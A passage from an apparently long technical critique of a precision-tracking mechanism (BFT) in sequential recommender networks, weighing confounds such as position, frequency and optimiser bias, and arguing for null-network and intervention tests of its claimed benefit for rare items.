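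The ranks may matter a lot, as one of the paper's own results suggests. When Long and colleagues tuned BFT for Amazon's beauty products, they dropped the small network, which appeared to overfit, and set the starting precisions from frequency alone. They also lowered the cap and trained for longer, and the improvement in hit rate rose from 1.0% to 2.55%. We can't tell which change helped, but BFT evidently doesn't need to learn each item's reliability to improve recommendations.

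### Position and sequence length

In SASRec, attention averages over more items later in a history, so an item's position affects its observation precision. The table assumes equal attention to all available positions, values with a variance of 0.1, and a prior precision of 13:

| Position in the history | λobs | K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 37 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 47 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 76 | 0.85 |

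Moving an item from fourth to eighth place raises its gain by 0.07, nearly as much as the published difference between rare and popular items. Position alone could produce much of that difference if popular items tended to come later in Sports histories. If rare items came later, as the analysis behind BiCoRec suggests for niche items, position would make the measured difference smaller than the real one. Long and colleagues do not report where rare and popular items occur in the histories.

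The BFT also has a recency decay, which starts at 0.99. If this multiplies an item's weight by 0.99 for each step back, an item 49 steps back has a weight of about 0.61, so the effective sample size again depends on position.

A position effect should appear even among occurrences of a single item, so a researcher can detect it by plotting one item's gain against its position. They can remove it by comparing rare and popular items at the same position. BERT4Rec attends in both directions, so there they should use the length of the whole history instead of position.

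### User activity on MovieLens

Long and colleagues checked one confound, the length of a user's history. In the MovieLens film ratings, history length correlates negatively with the frequency of the film held back for testing (r = −0.204). The held-back films have an average frequency of 933 for the least active fifth of users and 545 for the most active fifth.

They use this correlation to explain two awkward results. They attribute the 3.7% gain for the most popular films to the inactive users among those test cases. The most active users gained 7.9%, more than any other group, although BFT should help users with long histories least. They attribute this to active users' test films being rarer.

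Each explanation assumes that the other effect is real. To test them, the researchers would have to sort the cases by both user activity and film popularity, and see whether BFT still helps active users with popular films. The correlation also seems too weak for the first explanation. If the two variables followed a joint normal distribution, the least active fifth of users would supply about 28% of the popular films' test cases instead of 20%. If only those users benefited, by the 5.2% that Long and colleagues recorded for them, popular films would gain roughly 1.5%, less than half the actual gain.

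On Sports, the average frequency of the held-back items is between 35.9 and 38.8 in all five user activity groups, so user activity is unlikely to explain why rare items benefited more there. But this check covers the items the network has to predict, while the gain is measured at a position in the input, so the gain needs a separate check.

### Frequency in embeddings and vector lengths

A network can learn how common its inputs are without being given their frequencies. In *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024) used a linear function of each token's embedding to predict the average probability a language model gives that token. For GPT-2, the function accounted for 89% of the variance in the logarithm of that probability. For the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, it accounted for 86% with the output embeddings and 81% with the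 input embeddings. During Pythia's training, the output embeddings reflected token frequency before most parameters had moved far towards their final values.

In BFT, the small network that helps set the starting precision takes the item's embedding as input, so frequency could affect the precisions through the embedding even without the supplied ranks.

The length of an embedding can also depend on frequency, but the pattern varies with the model's design. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) compares versions of the language model OLMo-1B after 20 billion tokens of training. When the model has separate input and output embeddings, the input embeddings stay close to their initial lengths. When it uses one set for both input and output, length increases with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then decreases for the most common tokens. The original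 SASRec also uses one set of item embeddings for both input and output.

A state's length can affect precision through the normalisation step before a feed-forward layer. This step rescales the state to a standard size, so the same small change ends up smaller in a long state than in a short one. If the feed-forward layer has a J of 0.5 for one item, its effective J is about 0.25 for a second item whose state is twice as long but otherwise the same. A posterior precision of 40 then becomes 17.8 for the first item and 25.6 for the second, though their data are equally reliable. Long and colleagues leave this factor out of BFT's rule because adding it made no measurable difference, but it could matter in other networks.

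Frequency may also affect J directly. Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* that changing a rare token usually shifts a transformer's internal values more than changing a common one. If BFT's feed-forward layer behaved the same way, J would be larger for rare items and would lower their precision at Layer 2. The recorded difference goes the other way, and the repaired explanation in the previous section works only if J is larger for popular items. The comparison is loose, because changing a token is a bigger disturbance than the small changes J describes.

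To separate these effects, a researcher can record each state's length, J and gain, then compare items of similar frequency but different length. If the gain varies with length within such a group, the embedding is part of the explanation.

### Differences that do not affect the computation

Frequency can also change what an analysis finds even when the network processes rare and common inputs in the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied circuits, small sets of connections that account for most of a network's performance on a task. They used five Pythia models and a copying task in which the model should predict D after A B C D … A B C. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands and a mixed control group, then searched for a circuit three times per group in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

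The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were consistently larger. But connections that the search selected for only one band also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core that most bands shared achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the differences to the search, which removes connections one at a time. When several connections can do the same job, a small difference in the inputs may determine which one the search keeps.

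The tests could still detect real differences. In a control experiment with small transformers that used two separate rules, the same tests found differences in both circuits and computations. On the copying task, however, they could have missed specialisation worth less than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model.

BFT's gain comes from a formula rather than a search, so this exact problem doesn't arise. The study is still a reason for caution about the BFT result, because a systematic internal difference between rare and popular inputs may have little effect on the output.

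### Few updates for rare inputs

BFT is trained on batches of 256 histories. If each of the 35,598 Sports users supplies one history, a pass through the data takes about 139 batches. An item with three training reviews appears in at most three of them, while an item with 350 reviews appears in more than 90%. The rare item's embedding is therefore updated far fewer times using the contexts in which the item occurs.

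Wang and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter language model also learns rare tokens later than common ones. When training stops, rare inputs may therefore be at an earlier stage of learning. On the beauty data, Long and colleagues report that BFT was still improving when training stopped after 200 passes, while ordinary SASRec had levelled off by about 150.

The values for rare inputs can also be less settled. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tracked how far token embeddings moved around their average positions during later training. Rare tokens moved more in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, where the correlation between movement and log token frequency was about −0.5. The correlation was weak in one EuroBERT model (−0.2) and slightly positive in another (0.1).

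In an undertrained network, values remain close to where they started, and differences between them change as training continues. A researcher can check for both signs by saving the network at several stages of training and calculating the correlation at each. If the gap in gain between rare and popular items shrinks steadily, the published value may largely reflect when training stopped.

### Optimiser bias

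The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into parameter updates, can affect rare tokens differently from common ones even after long training. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) shows that a model trained with Adam, the optimiser Long and colleagues used, can converge to probabilities that are too low for rare tokens.

Training pushes a rare token's score down slightly whenever the token is not the correct answer, and up strongly when it is. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler optimiser than Adam, adds these pushes, and they balance when the predicted probability matches the token's frequency. Adam divides each push by a running average of the size of recent pushes. This average is largest just after the token appears, so Adam shrinks the upward push. The average then decays, so Adam divides the later downward pushes by smaller and smaller numbers. As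 a result, the pushes balance at a probability below the token's frequency.

The size of the bias depends on how long the optimiser's memory is compared with the gap between appearances. A setting called β₂ gives a memory of about 1/(1 − β₂) steps. For a simplified version of Adam and a token that appears at regular intervals, Kar derives

κ = (steps between appearances) × (1 − β₂)

predicted probability / true frequency = κ / (2 × (e^(κ/2) − 1))

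This is the limit for long gaps and long memories. With β₂ = 0.95, the memory is 20 steps:

| Steps between appearances | κ | Predicted probability as a share of true frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 77% |
| 40 | 2 | 58% |
| 100 | 5 | 22% |
| 200 | 10 | 3% |

Lowering the learning rate does not help, because it shrinks the upward and downward pushes equally.

Kar tested the theory on a small language model with data from a known random process. The model trained for 20,000 steps on batches of 256 examples. The table below shows the typical result for tokens that appear less than once every 20 batches, and the model's overall distance from the true probabilities (the KL divergence, for which lower is better):

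| Optimiser | Predicted probability as a share of training frequency | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 80% | 0.094 |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.95 | 7% | 0.228 |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.999 | 94% | 0.159 |
| AMSGrad, β₂ = 0.95 | 87% | 0.124 |
| Coupled Adam, β₂ = 0.95 | 84% | 0.124 |

AMSGrad stops the running average from decaying, and Coupled Adam shares one average across the vocabulary. In theory, neither should have the bias. Nor should SGD, so Kar attributes its shortfall to unfinished training. When tokens arrive at random intervals, the formula understates the bias for κ well above 1. In a simpler test near κ = 5, the probability was about 3% of the true frequency, compared with the 22% the formula predicts.

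The effect on BFT would depend on β₂, which Long and colleagues do not report. An item that is the right answer once per pass appears about every 139 steps. Its probability under the formula would be 97% of the correct value with β₂ = 0.999 but 11% with β₂ = 0.95.

Kar's result is about output probabilities, but the bias could also affect gains if the network uses the same embeddings for input and output, since it would then change the input too. Adam also shifts all the output embeddings together, which changes their lengths. To test for either effect, a researcher can retrain with a longer memory (a larger β₂) or with AMSGrad. If the correlation between frequency and gain changes with β₂ but not with the learning rate, the optimiser is a likely cause.

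### Learned variances as by-products of training

Some networks learn a variance for each prediction. *Selective Dyna-style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (2020) gives the usual training loss:

loss = (y − f)² / (2σ²) + ½ × log σ²

Here y is the true value, f the prediction and σ² the learned variance. For a given error, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error. This holds whether the error comes from noisy data, a network that is too small, or an input the network hasn't learned yet.

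*Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) explains that training divides each correction to a prediction by the predicted variance, σ². An error of 2 with a variance of 4 produces a correction of 0.5, while an error of 0.5 with a variance of 0.25 produces a correction of 2. The worse prediction gets the smaller correction, so it tends to stay bad and keep its high variance. Rare inputs are likely to start with bad predictions, so they could end up with low precisions even if their data were no noisier than the rest.

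*Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks* (2023) shows that a network's estimates of the mean and variance depend heavily on the training settings. It fits four networks to a simple curve with uneven noise, each with a different limit on how freely the variance can change. Without a limit, the network failed to learn the curve. With too strict a limit, it failed to learn how the noise varied, while a setting in between gave good estimates of both. *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2023) analyses an extreme case in which the network predicts a flat line and treats all variation in the data as noise.

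Researchers have tried training the prediction before the variance, or giving high-variance examples more weight to offset the division. According to *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026), most remedies add settings to tune and often make the predictions worse.

BFT is less exposed to this problem because it calculates its observation precision from the scatter of the values. But training sets its starting precisions and process noise to improve recommendations, which doesn't require them to match a real variance. A weaker form of the same feedback is also possible, because the gain scales the corrections that reach the attention output during training. A gain of 0.77 passes back about 9% less than a gain of 0.85. Kalman Linear Attention learns a precision for each token directly, so training has more freedom to set precisions that don't reflect noise.

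The clearest test uses artificial data in which rare and popular items are equally noisy. Any difference in learned precision between them must then come from something other than noise. With real data, a researcher can compare the learned variances with errors on new examples to see whether the variances predict error, but this doesn't show whether noise or poor learning causes the error.

### Stratifying, matching and partial correlation

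When a researcher has measured a possible confound, they can compare rare and popular items while holding it fixed. Imagine 100 occurrences of rare items and 100 of popular items, each with a gain of either 0.66 or 0.93. The table shows how many have the higher gain:

| | Early in the history | Late in the history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare items | 24 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 40 of 100 |
| Popular items | 6 of 20 | 64 of 80 | 70 of 100 |

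The average gain is 0.77 for rare items and 0.85 for popular ones, the same as the published values. These averages differ only because popular items tend to occur later in the history, where the higher gain is more common. Popularity has no effect on the gain at a given position. In each group, 30% of items have the higher gain early in the history and 80% have it late.

Stratifying means making the comparison separately within each position group, as above. In matching, the researcher pairs each rare occurrence with a popular one at a similar position and drops any without a partner. Here, matching leaves 20 early and 20 late occurrences of each kind. If the matched sample is typical, 22 of the 40 rare occurrences and 22 of the 40 popular ones have the higher gain, so the difference disappears.

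Partial rank correlation uses all the data. It takes the correlation between two rankings and removes the part that a third ranking accounts for:

ρ(FG given P) = (ρ_FG − ρ_FP × ρ_GP) / √((1 − ρ_FP²) × (1 − ρ_GP²))

In the example, the correlation is 0.30 between frequency F and gain G, 0.60 between frequency and position P, and 0.50 between gain and position. The product of the last two is 0.30, which equals the first, so the partial correlation between frequency and gain, controlling for position, is zero.

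Partial rank correlation works best when the gain consistently rises or consistently falls as the confound increases. In the earlier table, the gain falls from the first position to the second and then rises, so stratifying by exact position would be better. But stratifying and matching both require enough rare and popular items at each position, and there may be too few if the popular group contains only a few dozen products.

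### An unexpected correlation in kNN-Adapter

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *kNN-Adapter*, studied a language model, GPT-2, that also looks up similar passages in a datastore of text from a new subject area. The system mixes the two sources of predictions:

probability = w × (datastore prediction) + (1 − w) × (language model prediction)

Their adapter learns a separate mixing weight w for each token. In all four data sets, this weight correlated negatively with the token's frequency in the datastore. They had expected a positive correlation, since the system has more examples of common tokens to retrieve.

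Huang and colleagues attributed this to a confound. Tokens that are common in the datastore also tend to be common in GPT-2's original training data, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.48. GPT-2 already predicts those tokens well, so they need less help from the datastore. This sounds plausible, but Huang and colleagues did not test it by holding the original frequency fixed. Their published correlations are enough to do so with the partial correlation formula:

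| Data set | Weight and datastore frequency | Same, holding original frequency fixed | Weight and original frequency | Same, holding datastore frequency fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| BookCorpus | −0.43 | −0.38 | −0.21 | −0.03 |
| Enron emails | −0.35 | −0.25 | −0.29 | −0.15 |
| Amazon reviews | −0.51 | −0.48 | −0.19 | 0.06 |

Most of the negative correlation remains in the third column, which would be close to zero or positive if the explanation were sufficient. By contrast, the correlation with original frequency largely disappears once datastore frequency is fixed. Errors in the original frequency counts could leave some of the confound in place, but the explanation looks inadequate as it stands.

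Rare tokens also receive few updates, which may contribute to the link. Huang and colleagues note that tokens absent from the adapter's training data keep their initial weight of 0.1 or 0.2. If training lowers most of the weights it changes, common tokens will end up with lower weights than these absent tokens. Recalculating the correlations without the unchanged tokens would test this.

### Controlling for a step in the mechanism

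Adjustment can also remove a real effect. According to BFT's designers, rare items have a lower gain because the values in their contexts are more scattered. If so, frequency affects gain through scatter, and holding scatter fixed removes the effect the researcher wanted to measure.

In the earlier example of a simple chain, frequency affects the gain only through scatter, and the overall correlation is about 0.13. The mechanism produces all of this correlation, yet the partial correlation with scatter fixed is exactly zero, so a zero partial correlation does not show that the mechanism is absent. Holding both precisions fixed is even less informative, because they determine the gain completely and leave no variation to explain.

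Whether to adjust for position depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that rare items have noisier contexts, position is a confound, because a later position can raise the gain without any change in noise. If the claim is only that the gain reflects how much evidence attention has to average over, position is one of the things expected to affect it. The researcher should write down the assumed causes before choosing what to hold fixed, and report the correlation with and without each adjustment.

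## Comparing with networks that lack the mechanism

Stratifying, matching and partial correlation control only for confounds that a researcher has thought of and measured. A researcher can also run the same analysis on a null network, which lacks the proposed mechanism but receives the same histories, with the same items at the same positions. If the null network's gain also rises with item frequency, the correlation doesn't require the mechanism, even if nobody knows what else produces it.

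The published p-values compare BFT's correlations with zero, but a network that lacks the mechanism might not have a correlation of zero. Observation precision depends on position, so even an untrained BFT could show a correlation of 0.10 if popular items tended to come late in the Sports histories. The recorded 0.126 would then be only slightly above the untrained value. If untrained networks instead gave about −0.05, training would have had to reverse the sign, and 0.126 would be stronger evidence than the comparison with zero suggests.

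### The dead salmon and the random BERT

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals predicted the emotions in the photographs. It had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar result in a neural network. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through a copy of BERT with random parameters, which had learned nothing about language, and averaged its internal values over each sentence. Several of the main patterns of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive. A probe, a simple classifier trained on internal values, also predicted the sentiment better than chance. This is possible because even a random network gives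 each word its own consistent list of numbers, so different words produce different averages.

The revised version of November 2026 distinguishes four ways in which an explanation of a network can fail. BFT's internal measurement is open to all of them:

| Failure | Meaning | Example in BFT |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result would change with more or different data | The correlations come from one trained network |
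| Misspecification | No explanation of the chosen kind fits well | Frequency accounts for under 2% of the variance in gain ranks |
| Non-identifiability | Several explanations fit equally well | Two accounts match both recorded signs |
| Mismatch with the claim | The measurement answers a different question | A correlation stands in for a cause of better recommendations |

The researchers think the underlying problem is non-identifiability. Their example is a system that copies its input to two places and switches on its output if either copy is on. Removing one copy doesn't change the output, so an explanation based on either copy alone fits the system's ordinary behaviour perfectly.

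### A p-value from null networks

The paper's appendix turns the comparison with random networks into a test. The researcher builds B null networks, repeats the whole analysis on each, and calculates

p = (1 + number of null results at least as extreme) / (B + 1)

The added 1 counts the trained network among the possible results, so p can never be zero.

Suppose a researcher creates 20 untrained BFTs from different random seeds, runs the Sports histories through each, and correlates gain with frequency. If none of the 20 correlations reaches the published 0.126, p is 1/21, or 0.048. If three of them do, p is 4/21, or 0.19, and the published correlation is unremarkable for a network of this design, even though the test against zero would still give a p-value below 10^-65.

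The test is valid for any B, but B limits how small p can be. With 100 null networks, the smallest possible p is 0.0099. A researcher who tests all 384 stored quantities with a Bonferroni correction would need at least 7,679 null networks to find a significant result. Comparing the largest of the 384 correlations in the trained network with the largest in each null network needs fewer null networks, because it is a single test.

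The researchers tried their test on three probing tasks, with 100 null networks each:

| Task | Compared with guessing or a simple baseline | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | Every layer does better | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech, BERT | Large effects | Only the middle layers are better, and by less |
| Latitude and longitude of places, Pythia with 160 million parameters | Far better, even before the first layer | The final layers are clearly better |

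In the geography task, the null networks kept Pythia's trained embeddings and randomized only the layers above them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in the places' coordinates. Random layers lowered this to about 38% by the last layer, whereas the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained layers therefore improved on the embeddings, but by much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

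The test measures what training added. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the words and survives a pass through random layers, so the results do not mean that most of BERT's layers lack it.

### Choosing what to remove

A null network rules out only the explanations that it leaves intact. If it still receives each item's frequency rank and shows no correlation, for example, the rank alone cannot explain the trained network's correlation. The table gives the main choices for BFT, with what the designers' account and a rival account predict:

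| Comparison | Designers' account | Rival account |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies shuffled among items after recording | No correlation | No correlation, unless the original was chance |
| All parameters random | Gain no higher for popular items | Gain higher for popular items because of their positions |
| Layer 1's feed-forward layer randomized | Rare items lose their higher prior precision at Layer 2 | They keep it, because position produces it |
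| Early checkpoints | Correlation grows as rare-item hits improve | Correlation appears at once, or fades with training |
| Retrained with constant base precision | Correlation and rare-item improvement remain | Both shrink, because supplied popularity produces them |
| Retrained with the gain fixed | Rare-item improvement largely disappears | It remains, because attention weights or regularisation produce it |

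Shuffling the frequencies requires no new network, but it tests the same thing as the published p-values. It can rule out a chance match between the two rankings but doesn't control for any confounds.

An untrained BFT with random parameters would probably show the opposite of the published pattern. Its popular items start with more precision and its contexts are about equally noisy, so the formulas tend to give popular items a higher prior precision at Layer 2 and a lower gain. If 20 untrained networks showed this opposite pattern, that would be good evidence that training produced the recorded signs, but it wouldn't show how.

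A random network can be built in several ways. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared trained and random versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It used sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express another network's internal values as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. In many settings, standard scores for how easily a language model could explain these features were similar for trained and random networks. Some of the random networks used Pythia's actual starting parameters, and others used new random parameters with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The matched networks usually resembled the trained network more closely, probably because training changes the size of the parameters. Parameter size matters for BFT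 because larger feed-forward parameters tend to produce a larger J, and so a lower precision at the next layer. A researcher should therefore try both versions, and a third that keeps the trained item embeddings in case they carry the frequency information.

The revised explanation for the reversed prior precision assumes that the feed-forward layer at Layer 1 responds more strongly for popular items. Replacing that layer's parameters with random ones of the same size should remove the difference. The researcher also has to recompute the stored average of J, because the program will otherwise keep using the old one. The result is easier to interpret for the prior precision than for the gain, because Layer 2's attention would receive states unlike those in its training.

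Earlier checkpoints of a network can show whether a pattern existed before the training that supposedly caused it. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* examined the distribution of links between internal features in a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. The top 1% of receiving features had 42.7% of the total link weight, far more than in a shuffled version. A researcher who looked only at a copy trained by reinforcement learning might have attributed this concentration to that training, but the model had the same concentration beforehand. Similarly, if a correlation in BFT reached full strength before rare-item recommendations improved, it would be hard to credit the correlation with the improvement.

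**Constant or shuffled base precision.** Retraining with the same base precision for every item removes the supplied popularity ranks. On the designers' account, the difference in gain should remain or even grow, since a low starting precision raises a rare item's gain. Shuffling the ranks among items before training is more informative, because the researcher can then correlate the gain with both the true frequencies and the false ranks. A correlation with the false ranks would show that the network passes its input through to the gain, while a correlation with the true frequencies would show that it learns them from the histories.

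In the **fixed-gain** comparison, the researcher trains a new BFT with the gain held constant throughout, rather than changing the gain in a network that has already learned to rely on it. The choice of constant hardly matters, because the network can rescale its values to compensate, but it can no longer give different positions different gains. The program can still calculate the gain that the formula would have given, without using it. If that unused gain also had a correlation of 0.13 with frequency, the published correlation would give no evidence about whether the gain helps.

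*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares fully trained sparse autoencoders with versions in which one part was set to random values, then frozen or allowed to change only slightly while the rest was trained. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for full training, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. The trained parts had evidently compensated for the restricted one. A separate test on artificial data with known features showed that good scores can mislead, since three of the four designs accounted for about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

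### The comparisons that BFT's designers ran

Long and colleagues retrained networks in several ways to rule out other explanations. They compared the networks' accuracy but did not report their gains or precisions, so the results are evidence about whether BFT helps, but only indirect evidence about why.

#### The feed-forward control

HSTU, one of the three recommenders, normally has no feed-forward layer. BFT needs one, so the designers had to add it, and the improvement might have come from that layer alone. They therefore trained HSTU with the feed-forward layer but without BFT, using the same 20 seeds. The top-ten hit rates were:

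| Data set | HSTU | With feed-forward layer | With BFT | Change from adding BFT to the feed-forward version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments | 9.48% | 9.17% | 10.91% | +19.1% |
| Sports | 4.38% | 4.39% | 4.72% | +7.4% |
| Games | 12.32% | 12.44% | 13.00% | +4.5% |
| Toys | 6.83% | 6.77% | 7.05% | +4.2% |
| Beauty | 7.15% | 7.26% | 7.50% | +3.3% |
| MovieLens-1M | 24.70% | 25.60% | 25.40% | −0.8% |

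This is the best control in the paper. The feed-forward layer clearly does not explain the improvement on the five Amazon data sets, but it explains all of the improvement on MovieLens. There, the layer alone raised the hit rate by 3.6%, compared with 2.8% for the full BFT. The 0.8% difference could be chance, although two other measures of ranking quality fell by a statistically significant 1.2%.

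Long and colleagues conclude that precision tracking improves performance by 3–19% on five of the six data sets and helps most where data are sparse. But BFT also adds popularity ranks and a recency decay, and alters the attention weights. The control has none of these changes, so any of them could be responsible for the improvement.

The claim about sparsity is also doubtful. The designers call Instruments the sparsest Amazon category, but their table gives it a density (the share of possible user–item pairs that occur in the data) of 0.80%, about ten times that of the others. Instruments does have the fewest reviews per item, about 11, and is by far the smallest data set, with 1,429 users. A large improvement there fits the designers' account, but a regulariser would also produce one.

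#### The focal-loss comparison

Another possibility is that BFT works by giving some training examples more influence than others. Long and colleagues tested this on TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, which they trained to answer questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They replaced between 0% and 40% of the answer words in the training data with wrong ones. They compared BFT with focal loss, which multiplies each word's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives the correct word, so words the model already predicts well count for less.

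Across all noise levels, BFT's answers scored 3.5% higher than focal loss's (p = 0.005), and focal loss did no better than ordinary training. Long and colleagues therefore reject the reweighting explanation. But almost all of the difference comes from the data with no wrong words, where BFT scored 16.3% higher. At the other four noise levels, the differences were −0.5%, +0.1%, −0.9% and +2.1%, none significant.

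Focal loss is also a poor substitute for reweighting by reliability. The model usually gives a wrong answer word a low probability, so focal loss leaves the word's weight almost unchanged, whereas a method that discounts unreliable data should reduce it. The exponent γ was supposed to be learned, but training lasted only about 500 steps. If its parameter had the same learning rate as the rest of the model, γ could hardly have moved from its starting value of 0.69. The comparison therefore rules out only one reweighting scheme. A scheme that gives less weight to improbable words would be a fairer comparison.

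This version of BFT uses the same base precision for every token, so supplied popularity ranks cannot explain its advantage. This is evidence that BFT can help without those ranks, though on a different task from recommendation.

#### The settings that made no difference

Long and colleagues varied seven of BFT's settings one at a time on Amazon's beauty products, with 10 seeds for each value. Four had no measurable effect on the hit rate: the initial gain, the process-noise cap, the constant in the variance formula and the initial recency decay. They conclude that BFT is robust and that training reaches the same solution whatever the starting values of these quantities.

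Networks with quite different gains could recommend equally well, so equal hit rates do not show that the networks worked the same way internally. The results also fit the view that these quantities matter little. For example, process noise starts at about 0.0001, which would lower a precision of 60 only to 59.6. If training left it near that value, it would barely change the precision, so changing its cap would have no effect.

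The Beauty dataset is also poorly suited to detecting a loss of accuracy, because BFT improved SASRec's hit rate on it by only 1.0%, which was not significant. If the runs varied as much as in the main experiment, a comparison with 10 seeds per setting could detect only differences of about 0.9% or more, so a change that removed most of BFT's benefit could have gone unnoticed.

The other three settings (the learning rate for the precision parameters, the cap on precision and the length of the warm-up) each changed the hit rate by roughly 0.5–1%. This is some evidence that the precisions affect recommendations.

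#### The tuned Beauty run

In the tuned run on the same data, with starting precisions frozen at values based on item counts, BFT had a hit rate of 9.20%, compared with 8.98% for SASRec. BFT scored higher on 18 of 20 seeds. Long and colleagues take this as a sign that unsuitable settings had held BFT back. It could equally mean that most of the benefit comes from knowing which items are popular.

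A simple null network would distinguish between the two readings. Multiplying an attention weight by a precision is the same as adding the precision's logarithm to the attention score, so a researcher could add the same frozen numbers to SASRec's attention scores and leave its gain at 1. If this network also reached about 9.20%, the gain would be unnecessary on this data set.

### Learned and fixed precision in predictive coding

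*Closed-form predictive coding via hierarchical Gaussian filters* (Baskakovs, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) shows, in a different kind of network, why it helps to compare both accuracy and internal values. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer and learns from its own errors, whereas ordinary training sends one overall error back through the whole network. Precision determines how much each error counts. The paper compares networks that learned their precisions from the size of recent errors with null networks that did not. The task was to classify points on a four-armed spiral, with 10 random seeds for each design.

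The internal measurements of the 16-layer networks largely matched the theory's predictions. Learned precisions rose by several orders of magnitude and differed systematically between layers, while those in the null networks stayed flat. The precision-weighted errors were also steadier with learned precision. If Baskakovs and colleagues had stopped at these measurements, they could have presented them as confirmation that precision learning helps deep networks.

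But the 16-layer networks without precision learning classified the points more accurately. Baskakovs and colleagues suggest that the growing gap in precision between layers unbalanced the learning, and a weight-update rule containing a Kalman-like gain only partly corrected this. They switched off this form of precision learning in their main image-classification experiments, so it cannot explain the good results there.

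The internal values were therefore correct, but there was no benefit. The published evidence for BFT has a different gap. Its designers measured a benefit against null networks, and they measured internal values in one trained BFT, but they never measured both in the same comparison. Comparing twenty BFTs with twenty fixed-gain versions, and recording hit rates and unused gains for each, would fill this gap.

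### Whether a random network is too easy to beat

One objection is that almost any trained network should differ from a random one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls correcting such artefacts "a very low bar". A BFT could easily pass this comparison even if its gain contributed nothing, because training also changes embeddings, attention and everything else.

The objection is right about what passing proves, but some results fail even this test, as the sentiment probes did on every layer of BERT. Running 20 untrained networks also takes little computing, so there is not much reason to skip the test.

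A failed test also needs careful interpretation, because, as Heap and colleagues point out, a random network still does some simple computation, such as preserving structure in its input. This is especially relevant to BFT, whose formula lowers the gain when values are scattered, even without training. A correlation of 0.126 in untrained BFTs would mean that training was not needed to produce it, but the gain might still be responding to noise, as designed.

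A stricter test uses a null network that is as similar to BFT as possible, with only the disputed part missing. This requires retraining, which takes a lot of compute for large models. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* proves a related limit for comparisons with reruns of the same training. Under its assumptions, k reruns cannot give a p-value below 1/(k + 1), however large the effect. With four reruns, the minimum was 0.2, even though fine-tuning had a very large effect.

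The extra training is a weak reason for omitting these comparisons in BFT's case. The main recommendation results alone required 720 trained networks, covering three recommenders, six data sets and 20 seeds, with and without BFT. Another 20 networks with constant base precision and 20 with a fixed gain would have increased that number by less than 6%.

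## Changing the gain and observing the result

A BFT retrained with a fixed gain is a different network, with its own embeddings, attention weights and feed-forward layers. If its hit rate is lower, any of these could be the reason. To find out what the gain contributes in a trained network, a researcher has to change the gain in that network without changing its parameters, and see whether the recommendations get worse.

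If the gain produces the benefit, changing the gain should change the benefit. Recording the gain in ordinary runs can't test this, because other things vary with it. Rare items, for example, have a lower gain, but they also have different embeddings, contexts and precisions. To separate the gain from these, the researcher can run the same history through the network twice and change only the gain. Everything the network computes before the change is then identical in both runs.

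### Total, direct and mediated effects

A change inside a network can reach the output by several routes. In BFT, an item's prior precision affects the gain, but it also affects the attention weights. Suppose the network's score for the correct next item is

score = 2 + 0.1 × λ̂ − 2 × K

This formula is invented. The term 0.1 × λ̂ represents the route through the attention weights. The minus sign before the gain means that the context is misleading for this item, so a lower gain helps. If the observation precision is 4, raising the prior precision from 1 to 4 lowers the gain from 0.8 to 0.5. The researcher can then make three comparisons with the unchanged network:

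| What the researcher does | λ̂ | K | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | |
| Raises λ̂ and lets the gain respond | 4 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9, the total effect |
| Raises λ̂ but holds the gain at 0.8 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3, the direct effect |
| Keeps λ̂ but sets the gain to 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6, the mediated effect |

The gain mediates two-thirds of the total effect here. The direct and mediated effects add up to the total only because the formula has no interaction between the two terms. If the routes reinforced each other and the total effect were 1.1, the extra 0.2 would belong to neither route alone. Real networks are likely to have such interactions, so reporting all three measurements is better than reporting a single percentage.

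Long and colleagues write that the improvement for rare items is "mediated by a runtime mechanism", which in the table's terms means that much of BFT's effect on rare-item hits passes through the gain. Their correlations between gain and item frequency don't measure any of these effects.

### An early test in small recurrent networks

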